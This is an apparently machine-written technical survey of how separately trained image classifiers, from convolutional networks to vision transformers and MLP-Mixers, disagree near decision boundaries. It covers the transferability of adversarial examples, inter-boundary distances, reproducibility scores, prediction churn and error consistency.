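# Disagreement between neural network architectures on adversarial and near-boundary inputs, and what transferability implies

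## Classifiers, decision boundaries and perturbed inputs

Neural networks that learn the same classification task from similar data tend to reach similar accuracy, but they still label some inputs differently. Some of these are ordinary inputs close to the boundary between two classes. Others are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network mislabels them. An adversarial example computed on one network often fools a second network that the attacker has never accessed, a property called transferability. The second network may give the same wrong label as the first or a different wrong label, and quite often it still gives the correct one. Attackers use transferability against systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect. It is also evidence about how much separately trained networks have in common. Most of the research concerns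 image classifiers.

### Scores, labels and boundaries

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, which record the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It computes a score for every class on a fixed list and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Most networks finish with a function called softmax, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so that people can read them as the network's confidence. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes the label.

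Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 0.5 for "frog". It labels the photograph "cat", with a margin of 0.3. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the label is wrong. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top label changes from one class to another, and the margin is zero where such a boundary borders the region of the correct class. With many classes there are many boundaries. Near the cat photograph, one stretch of boundary may separate "cat" from "dog" and another "cat" from "frog". Further out, a boundary separates "dog" from "frog", and the wrong label an image gets after leaving the cat region depends on which side of this boundary it is on.

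The margin is a difference between scores and does not by itself give the image's distance from the boundary. For a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, the distance to the boundary between two classes is exactly the difference between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so finding the distance requires a search. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepFool, an algorithm that treats the boundaries as flat around the current point, steps to the nearest one, and repeats this until the label changes. The total length of the steps estimates the distance from the original image to the boundary.

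### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r that makes a network give the image x + r a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that people can hardly see. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

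Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. An l2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so the attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels. An l∞ budget limits the change to any single pixel but lets the attacker alter every pixel. Values of ε in the two norms are not comparable. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, an l∞ budget of 0.25 permits a perturbation with an l2 length of up to 0.25 × √784 = 7.

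Attacks also differ in aim and in what the attacker knows. A targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's weights, whereas in a black-box attack the attacker can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses both categories and has a separate heading for transferability. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a source model, also called a surrogate, and then submits the result to a black-box target model about which the attacker may know almost nothing.

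The best-known recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who derived it from the linear case. Take a score that is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε · m · n. No pixel has moved by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of pixels, and images have a great many of them. For a deep network, the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights. The loss J(x, y) is the quantity that training lowers, and it is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, records how the loss responds to each pixel. The one-step attack is

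x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, so the step uses the whole l∞ budget. For an l2 budget, the attacker adds the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker changes the input to lower the loss for the chosen wrong label. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, the sign-based step made a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

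Iterated methods take many small steps of this sort and recompute the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made a standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The momentum method steps along a running sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one. Taking more steps strengthens the attack on the source model, but not necessarily on the target. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed examples on Inception v3, a convolutional network. Against that network, a single step succeeded 72.3% of the time and repeated steps 100%. On a related network, Inception v4, the success rates were 28.2% for a single step, 22.8% for plain repeated steps and 48.8% for repeated steps with momentum.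 They attribute the lower rate for plain repetition to overfitting, because it ends at a point that depends on peculiarities of the source model.

### Three architecture families

An architecture is the arrangement of operations that turns pixels into scores. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer of a vision network as combining information at one position in the image, between positions, or both. In this account, families of architectures differ mainly in how they combine information between positions.

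A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 by 3, across the image and applies the same weights everywhere. Each output of an early layer therefore depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Deeper layers draw on larger areas, usually at lower resolution and with more channels (numbers per position). The design builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs.

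*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which relies much less on that assumption. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. Its layers alternate between self-attention, which updates every patch with a weighted mixture of all the patches, and a small network that works on each patch separately. Self-attention computes the weights from the content of the patches, so they differ from image to image. Distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer on, and the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

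The MLP-Mixer starts from the same patches but uses neither convolution nor attention. It arranges the image as a table with one row per patch and one column per channel. In each layer, a small fully connected network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) first processes each column, combining information across patches. A second MLP then processes each row, combining the channels within each patch. Unlike attention weights, the mixing weights are the same for every image after training.

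These designs can reach almost the same accuracy. Tolstikhin and colleagues compared large models first trained on the same collection of about 300 million images. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the vision transformer labelled 88.55% of the images correctly, the Mixer 87.94% and a convolutional network 87.54%. Similar accuracy does not determine how often the models agree. The transformer mislabels 11.45% of the images and the Mixer 12.06%, so the two could disagree on as few as 0.6% of the images, if their errors overlapped as much as possible and they gave the same wrong labels, or as many as 23.5%, if they never mislabelled the same image.

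### What a second model can do with an adversarial example

Take a photograph of a cat that two models both label "cat". An attacker perturbs it until the source model's label changes to "dog", then shows the perturbed image to the target model. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, distinguish three outcomes:

| Target model's label | Outcome |
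|---|---|
| cat | unfooled |
| dog | same mistake |
| frog, or any other wrong class | different mistake |

The transfer rate is the combined share of mistakes that match the source model's and mistakes that differ from it. Either kind is enough for an attacker who wants any error, but an attacker who wants the target model to answer "dog" needs it to repeat the source model's mistake.

Waseda and colleagues count only images that both models label correctly before the attack, and only perturbed versions that fool the source model. Without the first restriction, a model's ordinary errors can be mistaken for transfer. In an early test by Szegedy and colleagues, a heavily constrained linear classifier mislabeled 21.1% of adversarial examples generated using a small two-layer network, but it also mislabeled 21.2% of the same images without perturbation.

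### The first observations of transfer

Other results from the same experiments are harder to dismiss. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each half. All the networks misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images. The team then took the smallest perturbations that made a network from the first half misclassify images and tested them on a network of identical design from the second half. Its error rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The same enlargement raised the error rate of a network with different layer widths, trained on the first half, from 26.2% to 98%.

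The jump has a plausible geometric explanation. A minimal perturbation stops just past the source model's boundary, so a target model whose boundary lies slightly further out still gives the right label. A larger perturbation in the same direction crosses that boundary too. On this explanation, it was largely the direction of the perturbation that transferred in this experiment.

Goodfellow and colleagues also noticed that when two models both mislabel an adversarial example, they often choose the same wrong class. There would be no reason to expect this if each network had its own irregular boundaries. They hypothesized that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training data. Such a classifier stays nearly the same when trained on different samples of the data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the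 field, illustrates this with two logistic regressions, which are simple linear classifiers, trained to tell 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST. The two models have similar weights and therefore similar adversarial examples.

To test the hypothesis, Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and ran them through two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network is far from linear because it responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre. Of the examples that the maxout network got wrong, the linear model gave the same wrong label to 54.6% and the RBF network to 16.0%. Counting only the examples that the shallow model also got wrong, the shares were 84.6% and 54.3%. Of all the examples that the maxout network got wrong, the linear model therefore classified about 35% correctly, made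 the same mistake on 55% and made a different one on 10%. For the RBF network, the split was roughly 70%, 16% and 14%.

The hypothesis predicts the linear model's closer agreement. The RBF network's agreement is harder to explain, because it exceeds the 11% expected from a random pick among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network also behaves in a partly linear way, since it matched the linear model about as often as it matched the maxout network. But some digits look alike, such as 4 and 9, and any two classifiers might make the same mistake for that reason alone. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the researchers did not think that linearity accounted for every shared mistake.

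Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement on inputs that were not small perturbations of existing images. They evolved abstract patterns, meaningless to people, until an ImageNet network assigned them to one of its 1,000 classes with high confidence. A second network with the same architecture but different random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of them. Between two different convolutional architectures, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, the share fell to 20.7% or 17.3%, depending on which network the images were evolved for. Both figures are far above the roughly 0.1% expected from random guessing, but the two networks still disagreed on about four fifths of the images.

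An explanation of adversarial mistakes has to account for both agreement and disagreement between networks. Waseda and colleagues found different mistakes even between networks with the same architecture and starting weights, though the mistakes should match if all networks were close copies of one linear classifier. But independent networks can also pick the same wrong class out of a thousand, which they would have no reason to do if mistakes were accidents of each training run. Researchers were still looking for a mechanism in 2025. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) both investigate superposition as a possible mechanism. In superposition, a network packs many features into shared internal dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others.

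## How far apart the decision boundaries of two models lie

Suppose two models both label a photograph "cat". Adding increasing multiples of one fixed perturbation moves the photograph along a straight line through input space. One model's label changes at a distance of 1.6 and the other's at 2.0, so the models disagree on every input between those points. Such a gap exists in every direction in which the two boundaries do not coincide, and together the gaps form a region of disagreement. If the gaps are all narrow, the region has little volume and few ordinary images fall inside it, but an attacker who stops just past the source model's boundary deliberately puts an input there.

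How much such a region matters therefore depends on where the inputs are. Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, illustrate this with two-dimensional synthetic data. A logistic regression and a decision tree gave the same label on 95% of the input space, yet their accuracies differed by 12 percentage points because many of the test points lay in the thin strips where they disagreed. Conversely, a support vector machine and a small neural network were both 94% accurate but agreed on only 45% of the space. The team also compared pruned and unpruned decision trees on 92 real datasets. On several of these, the two trees agreed on more than 80% of the held-out data but on less than 30% of points drawn uniformly from the input space, so a similarity figure for two models means little unless one knows which inputs it covers.

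### Distances along a line

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the gap along chosen lines. They start at an image x and pick a second point x′, which gives a direction d of length one:

d = (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂.

The minimum distance of a model f is the smallest ε > 0 for which f(x + εd) differs from f(x). The inter-boundary distance of two models is the absolute difference between their minimum distances from the same image in the same direction. The team used three directions:

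- The legitimate direction points to the nearest test image with a different label.
- The adversarial direction points to an adversarial example computed on the source model.
- The random direction points to a randomly drawn input that the source model puts in a different class from x.

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected neural network by moving away from each image in adversarial, legitimate and random directions, in steps of 0.05. Boundaries were closest to the image in adversarial directions and furthest in random ones. For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. In the legitimate direction, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the image, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from that boundary.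 The pattern also held for malware detection. However, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the support vector machine was the source model. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is because it handles the ten classes by training one classifier per class against all the rest.

The distances measured for two neural networks show why transfer is common. In the adversarial direction, the source model's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the target's boundary was on average 0.32 from the source's, so the target's boundary was on average at most 1.96 from the image. The attack used perturbations of length 5, which go well past both boundaries. With an adversarially trained target, the average distance between the two boundaries grew to 0.63. This raises the upper limit on the target boundary's average distance from the image to 2.27, which is still less than half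 the length of the perturbation.

These distances also fit the jump in transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their perturbations. On a 784-pixel digit, the smaller perturbations had an l2 length of 0.06 × 28 ≈ 1.7, close to the average minimum distance of 1.64. The larger ones had a length of 2.8, which would exceed the average distance to the target model's boundary in the later study. The two teams used different networks and attacks, so the match is only rough.

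The measurements have limits as a general explanation of transfer. They are averages, and the gap is wider on some images. They also record where a label first changes but not what the new label is, so they cannot show whether two models make the same mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adversarial training barely moves the boundary and mostly spoils the gradients an attacker would follow. Later results contradict this as a general claim. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training moved the boundary of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, much farther from the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Perturbations with an l2 length of 0.5, optimised for each network, reduced the accuracy of a normally trained copy from 95.25% to zero and that of an adversarially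 trained copy from 90.83% to 65.4%.

### How many directions two models share

A line covers one direction, but an image of 784 pixels can move in 784 mutually perpendicular ones. Tramèr and colleagues therefore counted how many perpendicular, or orthogonal, perturbations of an image change its label. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image. For small changes, a perturbation r raises the loss by about g · r. Suppose the label changes once the loss has risen by γ. The shortest way to achieve this is to follow the gradient for a length of γ/‖g‖. Let α be that length as a fraction of the budget ε. The largest possible number of orthogonal perturbations that stay within the budget and all raise the loss by γ is then

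k = ⌊1/α²⌋,

as long as this does not exceed the number of pixels. The reason is Pythagoras's theorem. The squared components of g along orthogonal directions add up to at most ‖g‖², and each successful direction needs a share of at least α². If the direct route takes a fifth of the budget, there is room for 25 directions.

With perturbations of length 5 on MNIST, the averages per image were as follows.

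| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the source model | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the target model | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The convolutional networks shared only about two directions out of fifteen, yet a one-step attack transferred between them in 68% of cases. The transfer rate can be high even when two models share few of their weak directions, as long as they share the one the attacker uses. The mixtures probably do better than the separate directions because a mixture with positive weights lies closer to the gradient than a typical single direction.

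The table does not give a clean comparison of architecture families, because the fully connected source was a shallower version of its target, whereas the two convolutional networks had different layers and filter sizes. The count also depends on the budget ε, and in this approximation doubling ε quadruples the count.

Another of the team's methods searched only the area around the image in which the source network is exactly linear. It found 2.58 directions per image, of which 0.45 transferred. Its single perturbations transferred 17% of the time, compared with 95% for the one-step gradient attack on the same networks. This would be expected if searching only near the image tends to find points that lie between the two models' boundaries. In malware detection, where an attacker can switch features on or off, the team found 42 separate sets of at most ten features that fooled the source model,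 of which 22 transferred on average.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the count on larger networks with a more exact search. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the nearest point on the boundary, then the nearest one in a direction orthogonal to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. On the normally trained ResNet-50, a perturbation of length 0.25 along the tenth direction still reduced accuracy to 10.48%. The boundary also stayed mostly close in the directions between these. Adversarial examples therefore fill large connected regions, which are more likely than isolated pockets to overlap between two models.

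They also compared ResNet-50 with WideResNet-70-16, a much larger related network. With normal training, the two networks' boundaries had similar distances and curvature. Adversarial training changed both properties far more than the choice of network did. This evidence of similarity is limited because both networks are convolutional and the team measured each one in the directions where its own boundary was closest. Two boundaries can be equally close to an image but lie in different directions from it.

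### Agreement on planes between images

Adversarial directions cover inputs that someone has chosen to cause errors. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, wanted a broader view of the space around ordinary images. Their reproducibility score compares two models as follows:

1. Draw three images at random from the CIFAR-10 training set.
2. Take the flat plane that passes through all three, whose points are blends of the images.
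3. Spread 2,500 points over the part of the plane that contains the images, plus a small border.
4. Let both models label every point, and compute the share of points on which the labels match.
5. Repeat this for 500 triplets of images and average the shares.

The score is thus one minus the disagreement rate on these planes. Points drawn uniformly from the whole input space would be of little use for this comparison, because a network whose output varies smoothly is nearly constant over most of that space, as Somepalli and colleagues proved. In their tests, a DenseNet, which is a convolutional network, labelled every image of random pixels "bird".

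Networks with the same architecture but different random seeds had similar but not identical decision boundaries. Two ResNet-18 networks agreed on 83.74% of the points and, according to the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, on 95.96% of ordinary test images. For MLP-Mixers, the figures were 66.51% and 82.55%. Networks that rarely disagree on real photographs can still have noticeably different boundaries between those photographs.

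The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, also affected the score. Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are standard optimisers. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) modifies an optimiser to favour weights around which the loss stays low. The table gives reproducibility across seeds, with test accuracy in brackets.

| | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
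| ResNet-18 | 79.81% (93.04%) | 83.74% (95.30%) | 87.22% (95.68%) |
| VGG-19 | 81.19% (92.87%) | 80.92% (93.13%) | 84.21% (93.90%) |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% (82.22%) | 66.51% (82.04%) | 68.06% (82.18%) |
| Vision transformer | 69.55% (70.89%) | 75.13% (75.49%) | 75.19% (74.72%) |

SAM gave the highest reproducibility score for every architecture, although its gain over SGD was negligible for the transformer. SGD was more reproducible than Adam for only two of the four architectures, although the researchers describe it as the more reproducible of the two. Width had a clearer effect. The widest network tested, a WideResNet with 30 times the usual number of filters, was the most reproducible, at 86.61%.

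The convolutional networks had very similar boundaries, whether or not they used skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The boundaries of the vision transformer, the MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed from those of the convolutional networks and from each other. On one plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, the transformer and the Mixer consistently produced an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked.

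Accuracy confounds this comparison. The vision transformer was a small six-layer model trained from scratch, and it labelled about 75% of test images correctly, compared with 95% for ResNet-18. Two models with these accuracies must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images. Somepalli and colleagues write that ResNet-18 and the transformer make similar predictions on test data, but their accuracy figures rule this out. Part of the apparent difference between families is probably due to the transformer being poorly trained.

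The Mixer was more accurate than the transformer, at 82%, but its boundaries varied more from seed to seed, so accuracy does not explain all the differences. A fair test of the effect of architecture would need transformers and convolutional networks of equal accuracy, such as the large pretrained models that Tolstikhin and colleagues compared.

### What distillation copies

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained teacher, and is one way to deliberately bring two networks' boundaries closer. Two networks trained on the same data already agree on most inputs, so measuring the effect requires a control. Somepalli and colleagues used a second network with the student's architecture and starting weights, trained without the teacher. In almost every combination of architectures, the distilled student's boundaries were closer to the teacher's than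 the control's were.

Newer studies also find that distillation makes a student model's outputs more like its teacher's, but not identical. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examines classifiers for jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested and more than halved the average divergence between them. The students also picked up some of the teachers' mistakes, though distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), even students with the same architecture as their teacher never matched all of its labels. Students that agreed more with the teacher also gained more from distillation.

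In *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), a student model distilled from several teachers had a boundary that closely followed theirs near the image. Further out, the teachers' regions were large and irregular, while the student's was small and almost circular. One-step attacks computed on the student transferred well, but iterated attacks, which follow its boundary further from the starting point, transferred less well. If this holds generally, two models' agreement close to an image is weak evidence that they agree a few steps away.

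### Why boundaries break up at the interpolation threshold

Widening a network makes its decision boundaries more reproducible only above a certain width. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at different widths k (the standard network has k = 64) after giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels. Very narrow and very wide networks had smooth boundaries that changed little between random seeds. Around k = 10, where test error also peaked, the decision regions broke into many small pieces that differed between training runs.

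This width is close to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit its training labels. Linear regression shows why models near this threshold are unstable. With fewer weights than examples, the model cannot fit every label, so errors in individual labels largely average out. With about as many weights as examples, there is essentially one exact fit, which includes every wrong label. Some combinations of weights barely affect the predictions on the training data, so they must change enormously to fit a small error. With many more weights than examples, there are many exact fits, and training tends to find a smooth one. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, state precisely that in linear models the variance of the solution diverges where the covariance matrix of the data becomes singular (has no inverse). They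 note that deep networks still lack a complete theory.

Somepalli and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the simpler explanation that the fragments are just the islands a network has to draw around mislabelled images. First, wide networks also fit almost all the wrong labels, but with far fewer fragments, so most of the fragments at the threshold are unnecessary for fitting the data. Second, as width increases beyond the threshold, the average distance from a mislabelled image to the boundary grows while the test error falls. If the islands caused the errors, larger islands should increase the test error. The analogy with linear models is imperfect, however, because at k = 10 the network had not yet fitted all the mislabelled images.

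Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, reproduced the peak with smaller convolutional networks and also found it in the hidden layers. They ruled out unusually large weights as the cause and consider the mechanism unknown. Wrong labels strengthen the effect but are not necessary for it. Somepalli and colleagues saw a weaker peak on clean data, at about k = 7. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-100, the loss around training images also changes most sharply at the threshold, even without added label errors.

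The standard ResNet-18 is well past the threshold on CIFAR-10, so fragmentation is a poor explanation for disagreement between networks of normal size. It could account for most of the disagreement in a comparison that includes very small networks.

### What lines and planes leave out

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a plane through three images covers only two of those dimensions. An adversarial direction would lie in that plane only by chance. Two models could therefore have a high reproducibility score and still differ in the directions that matter to an attacker. They could also have a low score and similar boundaries in those directions, because Tramèr and colleagues measured distances only along chosen lines.

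A flat slice can also make one region look like several. Two patches of "cat" that look separate on a plane may connect above or below it, just as a slice through a bent pipe can show two separate rings. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) presents evidence that decision regions in the full input space are in one piece and have no holes that would stop a loop from shrinking to a point. Fragmentation scores therefore measure how often the label changes along a slice, not the number of separate regions.

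Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The reproducibility score uses 1.25 million points per pair of models, but neighbouring points on a plane usually get the same label, so the effective sample size is closer to 500, the number of planes. If agreement varied between planes with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error would be 20/√500, or about 0.9 points. The transformer's gain of 0.06 points from SAM would then be indistinguishable from noise. Scores also vary between training runs, and the published ones are based on three to five runs per architecture. Paiton and colleagues used a single run of each CIFAR-10 network, after finding little variation between seeds on MNIST.

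Measurements of internal activations do not fill these gaps, because two networks can compute similar outputs from dissimilar activations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Different outputs do imply different activations at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the difference. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compared the activations of convolutional networks and transformers and found that architecture family was the main predictor of similarity. This finding leaves open how far apart the boundaries of the two families lie. It is also compatible with the small effect of architecture that Paiton and colleagues found, both because similar outputs can come from dissimilar activations and because they compared two convolutional networks.

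## Disagreement on ordinary and ambiguous inputs

The disagreement rate of two networks is the share of ordinary test images that they label differently because the images fall between the networks' boundaries. Engineers call this rate churn when they compare a retrained system with its earlier version. The networks' accuracies limit the rate but do not determine it, so it has to be measured.

### Two training runs of one network

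In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained one standard convolutional network ten times for each dataset. The runs differed in their initial weights, the order of the training images and the random alterations made to those images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals. The last two columns split the test images by whether the first run of a pair labelled them correctly.

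| | Test error | Disagreement between runs | Where the first run is right | Where the first run is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| SVHN | 12.8% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| iNaturalist | 39.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% |

These figures also show that two runs often make the same mistake even on unperturbed images. When one run mislabels an ImageNet image, a second run repeats the mistake in 55% of cases. If each run is equally often the only one that is right, the second run gives the correct label in about 19% of cases and makes a different mistake in about 26%. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 are 46%, 41% and 13%.

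Removing the randomness from training reduces churn but may not eliminate it. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, churn was about 8% when every source of randomness varied and just under 6% when the runs started from the same weights. Fixing only the order of the images made almost no difference. Fixing every source brought churn to zero on CPUs, but it was still 3.7% on GPUs, whose arithmetic varies slightly from run to run.

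The split images should be close calls, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved a version of this. Their result uses the gap between a network's highest and second-highest class probabilities, which, unlike the margin, can be computed without knowing the correct class. Two networks can choose different labels only if their probabilities, compared class by class, differ in total by more than the smaller of their two gaps. If a network gives "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.45, a slight change can reverse the order. If it gives them 0.98 and 0.01, a second network has to assign very different probabilities to disagree. However, the probabilities also changed substantially between runs, so the researchers concluded that near-ties don't fully explain churn.

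### Equally accurate models, different diagnoses

In medicine or lending, a disagreement between two models can mean a different decision about a person. When equally accurate models make different predictions for the same individual, researchers in these areas call this predictive multiplicity. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, use "Rashomon set" for the collection of such models. The underlying problem is called underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure do not single out one model.

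Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of several networks on five kinds of medical image. The copies started from the same pretrained weights, except for a randomly initialised final layer. Within each of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, the copies' accuracies did not differ significantly at the 95% level, except for two copies in one combination. Yet the share of images on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for a convolutional network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. These shares are not comparable with churn between two runs, because one differing prediction among 50 is enough for an image to be counted.

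A larger network reduced multiplicity only where it was also more accurate. On eye scans and breast ultrasound, replacing a small EfficientNet with a larger one raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the share of images with a unanimous label by 9.9 and 12.8 points, respectively. On X-rays, neither figure changed by more than 0.2 points, but 5.2% of the images switched between unanimous and disputed labels. Upgrading a model can therefore change which patients get an arbitrary answer even when its average performance stays the same.

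Several methods reduce this disagreement. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained two networks side by side with a penalty for differing, then kept one of them. Churn between independent runs of this method was 11.5% on ImageNet, compared with 15.2% for standard training, and accuracy rose slightly. Haghighat and colleagues propose correcting outlying labels and local biases, and adjusting pairs of models where they conflict. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested an algorithm that reconciles models in pairs and found that their predictions became almost identical. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), bagging, which trains each member of an ensemble on a different resample of the data, reduced churn in every repetition of the experiment. Ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds did not reduce it consistently.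 None of these results implies a matching gain in accuracy, since models can also agree on a wrong label.

### Error consistency

Raw agreement is a poor way to compare architectures, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each model's answer is correct. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies. If the models' errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

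c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the images. With c_obs as the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 1 if the models fail on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative if they overlap less.

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the images. If they instead match on 94%, then κ = (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18 ≈ 0.67. Out of 1,000 images, both are right on 870, both are wrong on 70, and each is wrong alone on 30. Independent models with the same accuracy would share only 10 errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for equally accurate models as the share of answers that one model would have to copy from the other, answering independently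 the rest of the time, to produce the observed overlap.

The measure doesn't account for which wrong label a model gives, so two models that label a cat "dog" and "frog" count as consistent. Its maximum also falls below 1 when the models' accuracies differ. For models with accuracies of 95% and 75%, like the ResNet-18 and the small vision transformer that Somepalli and colleagues compared, κ cannot exceed 0.27 even if every error of the better model is also an error of the worse one. A low value may therefore reflect only a difference in accuracy.

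#### Values for different architectures

Architectures agree on ordinary photographs considerably more than chance would predict. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models of many designs, including AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNets and DenseNets. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. This gives a κ of roughly 0.6. The ImageNet runs of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, which all used one architecture, give about 0.76 by the same formula. Part of the difference comes from the unequal accuracies of the 66 models.

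Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, removed most of that confound by comparing a ResNet-50 with other models whose ImageNet accuracy was between 74% and 78%. For each pair, they counted the images that only one model labelled correctly. This number was smallest when the other model was a rerun with a new seed. It grew with changes to the training settings, then to the architecture, then to the training objective, and was largest for models trained on different data. Architecture therefore matters even at similar accuracy, but less than the objective or the data. Models with a different architecture did not specialize in particular classes, whereas CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, did better than the ResNet on human-made objects and worse on nature.

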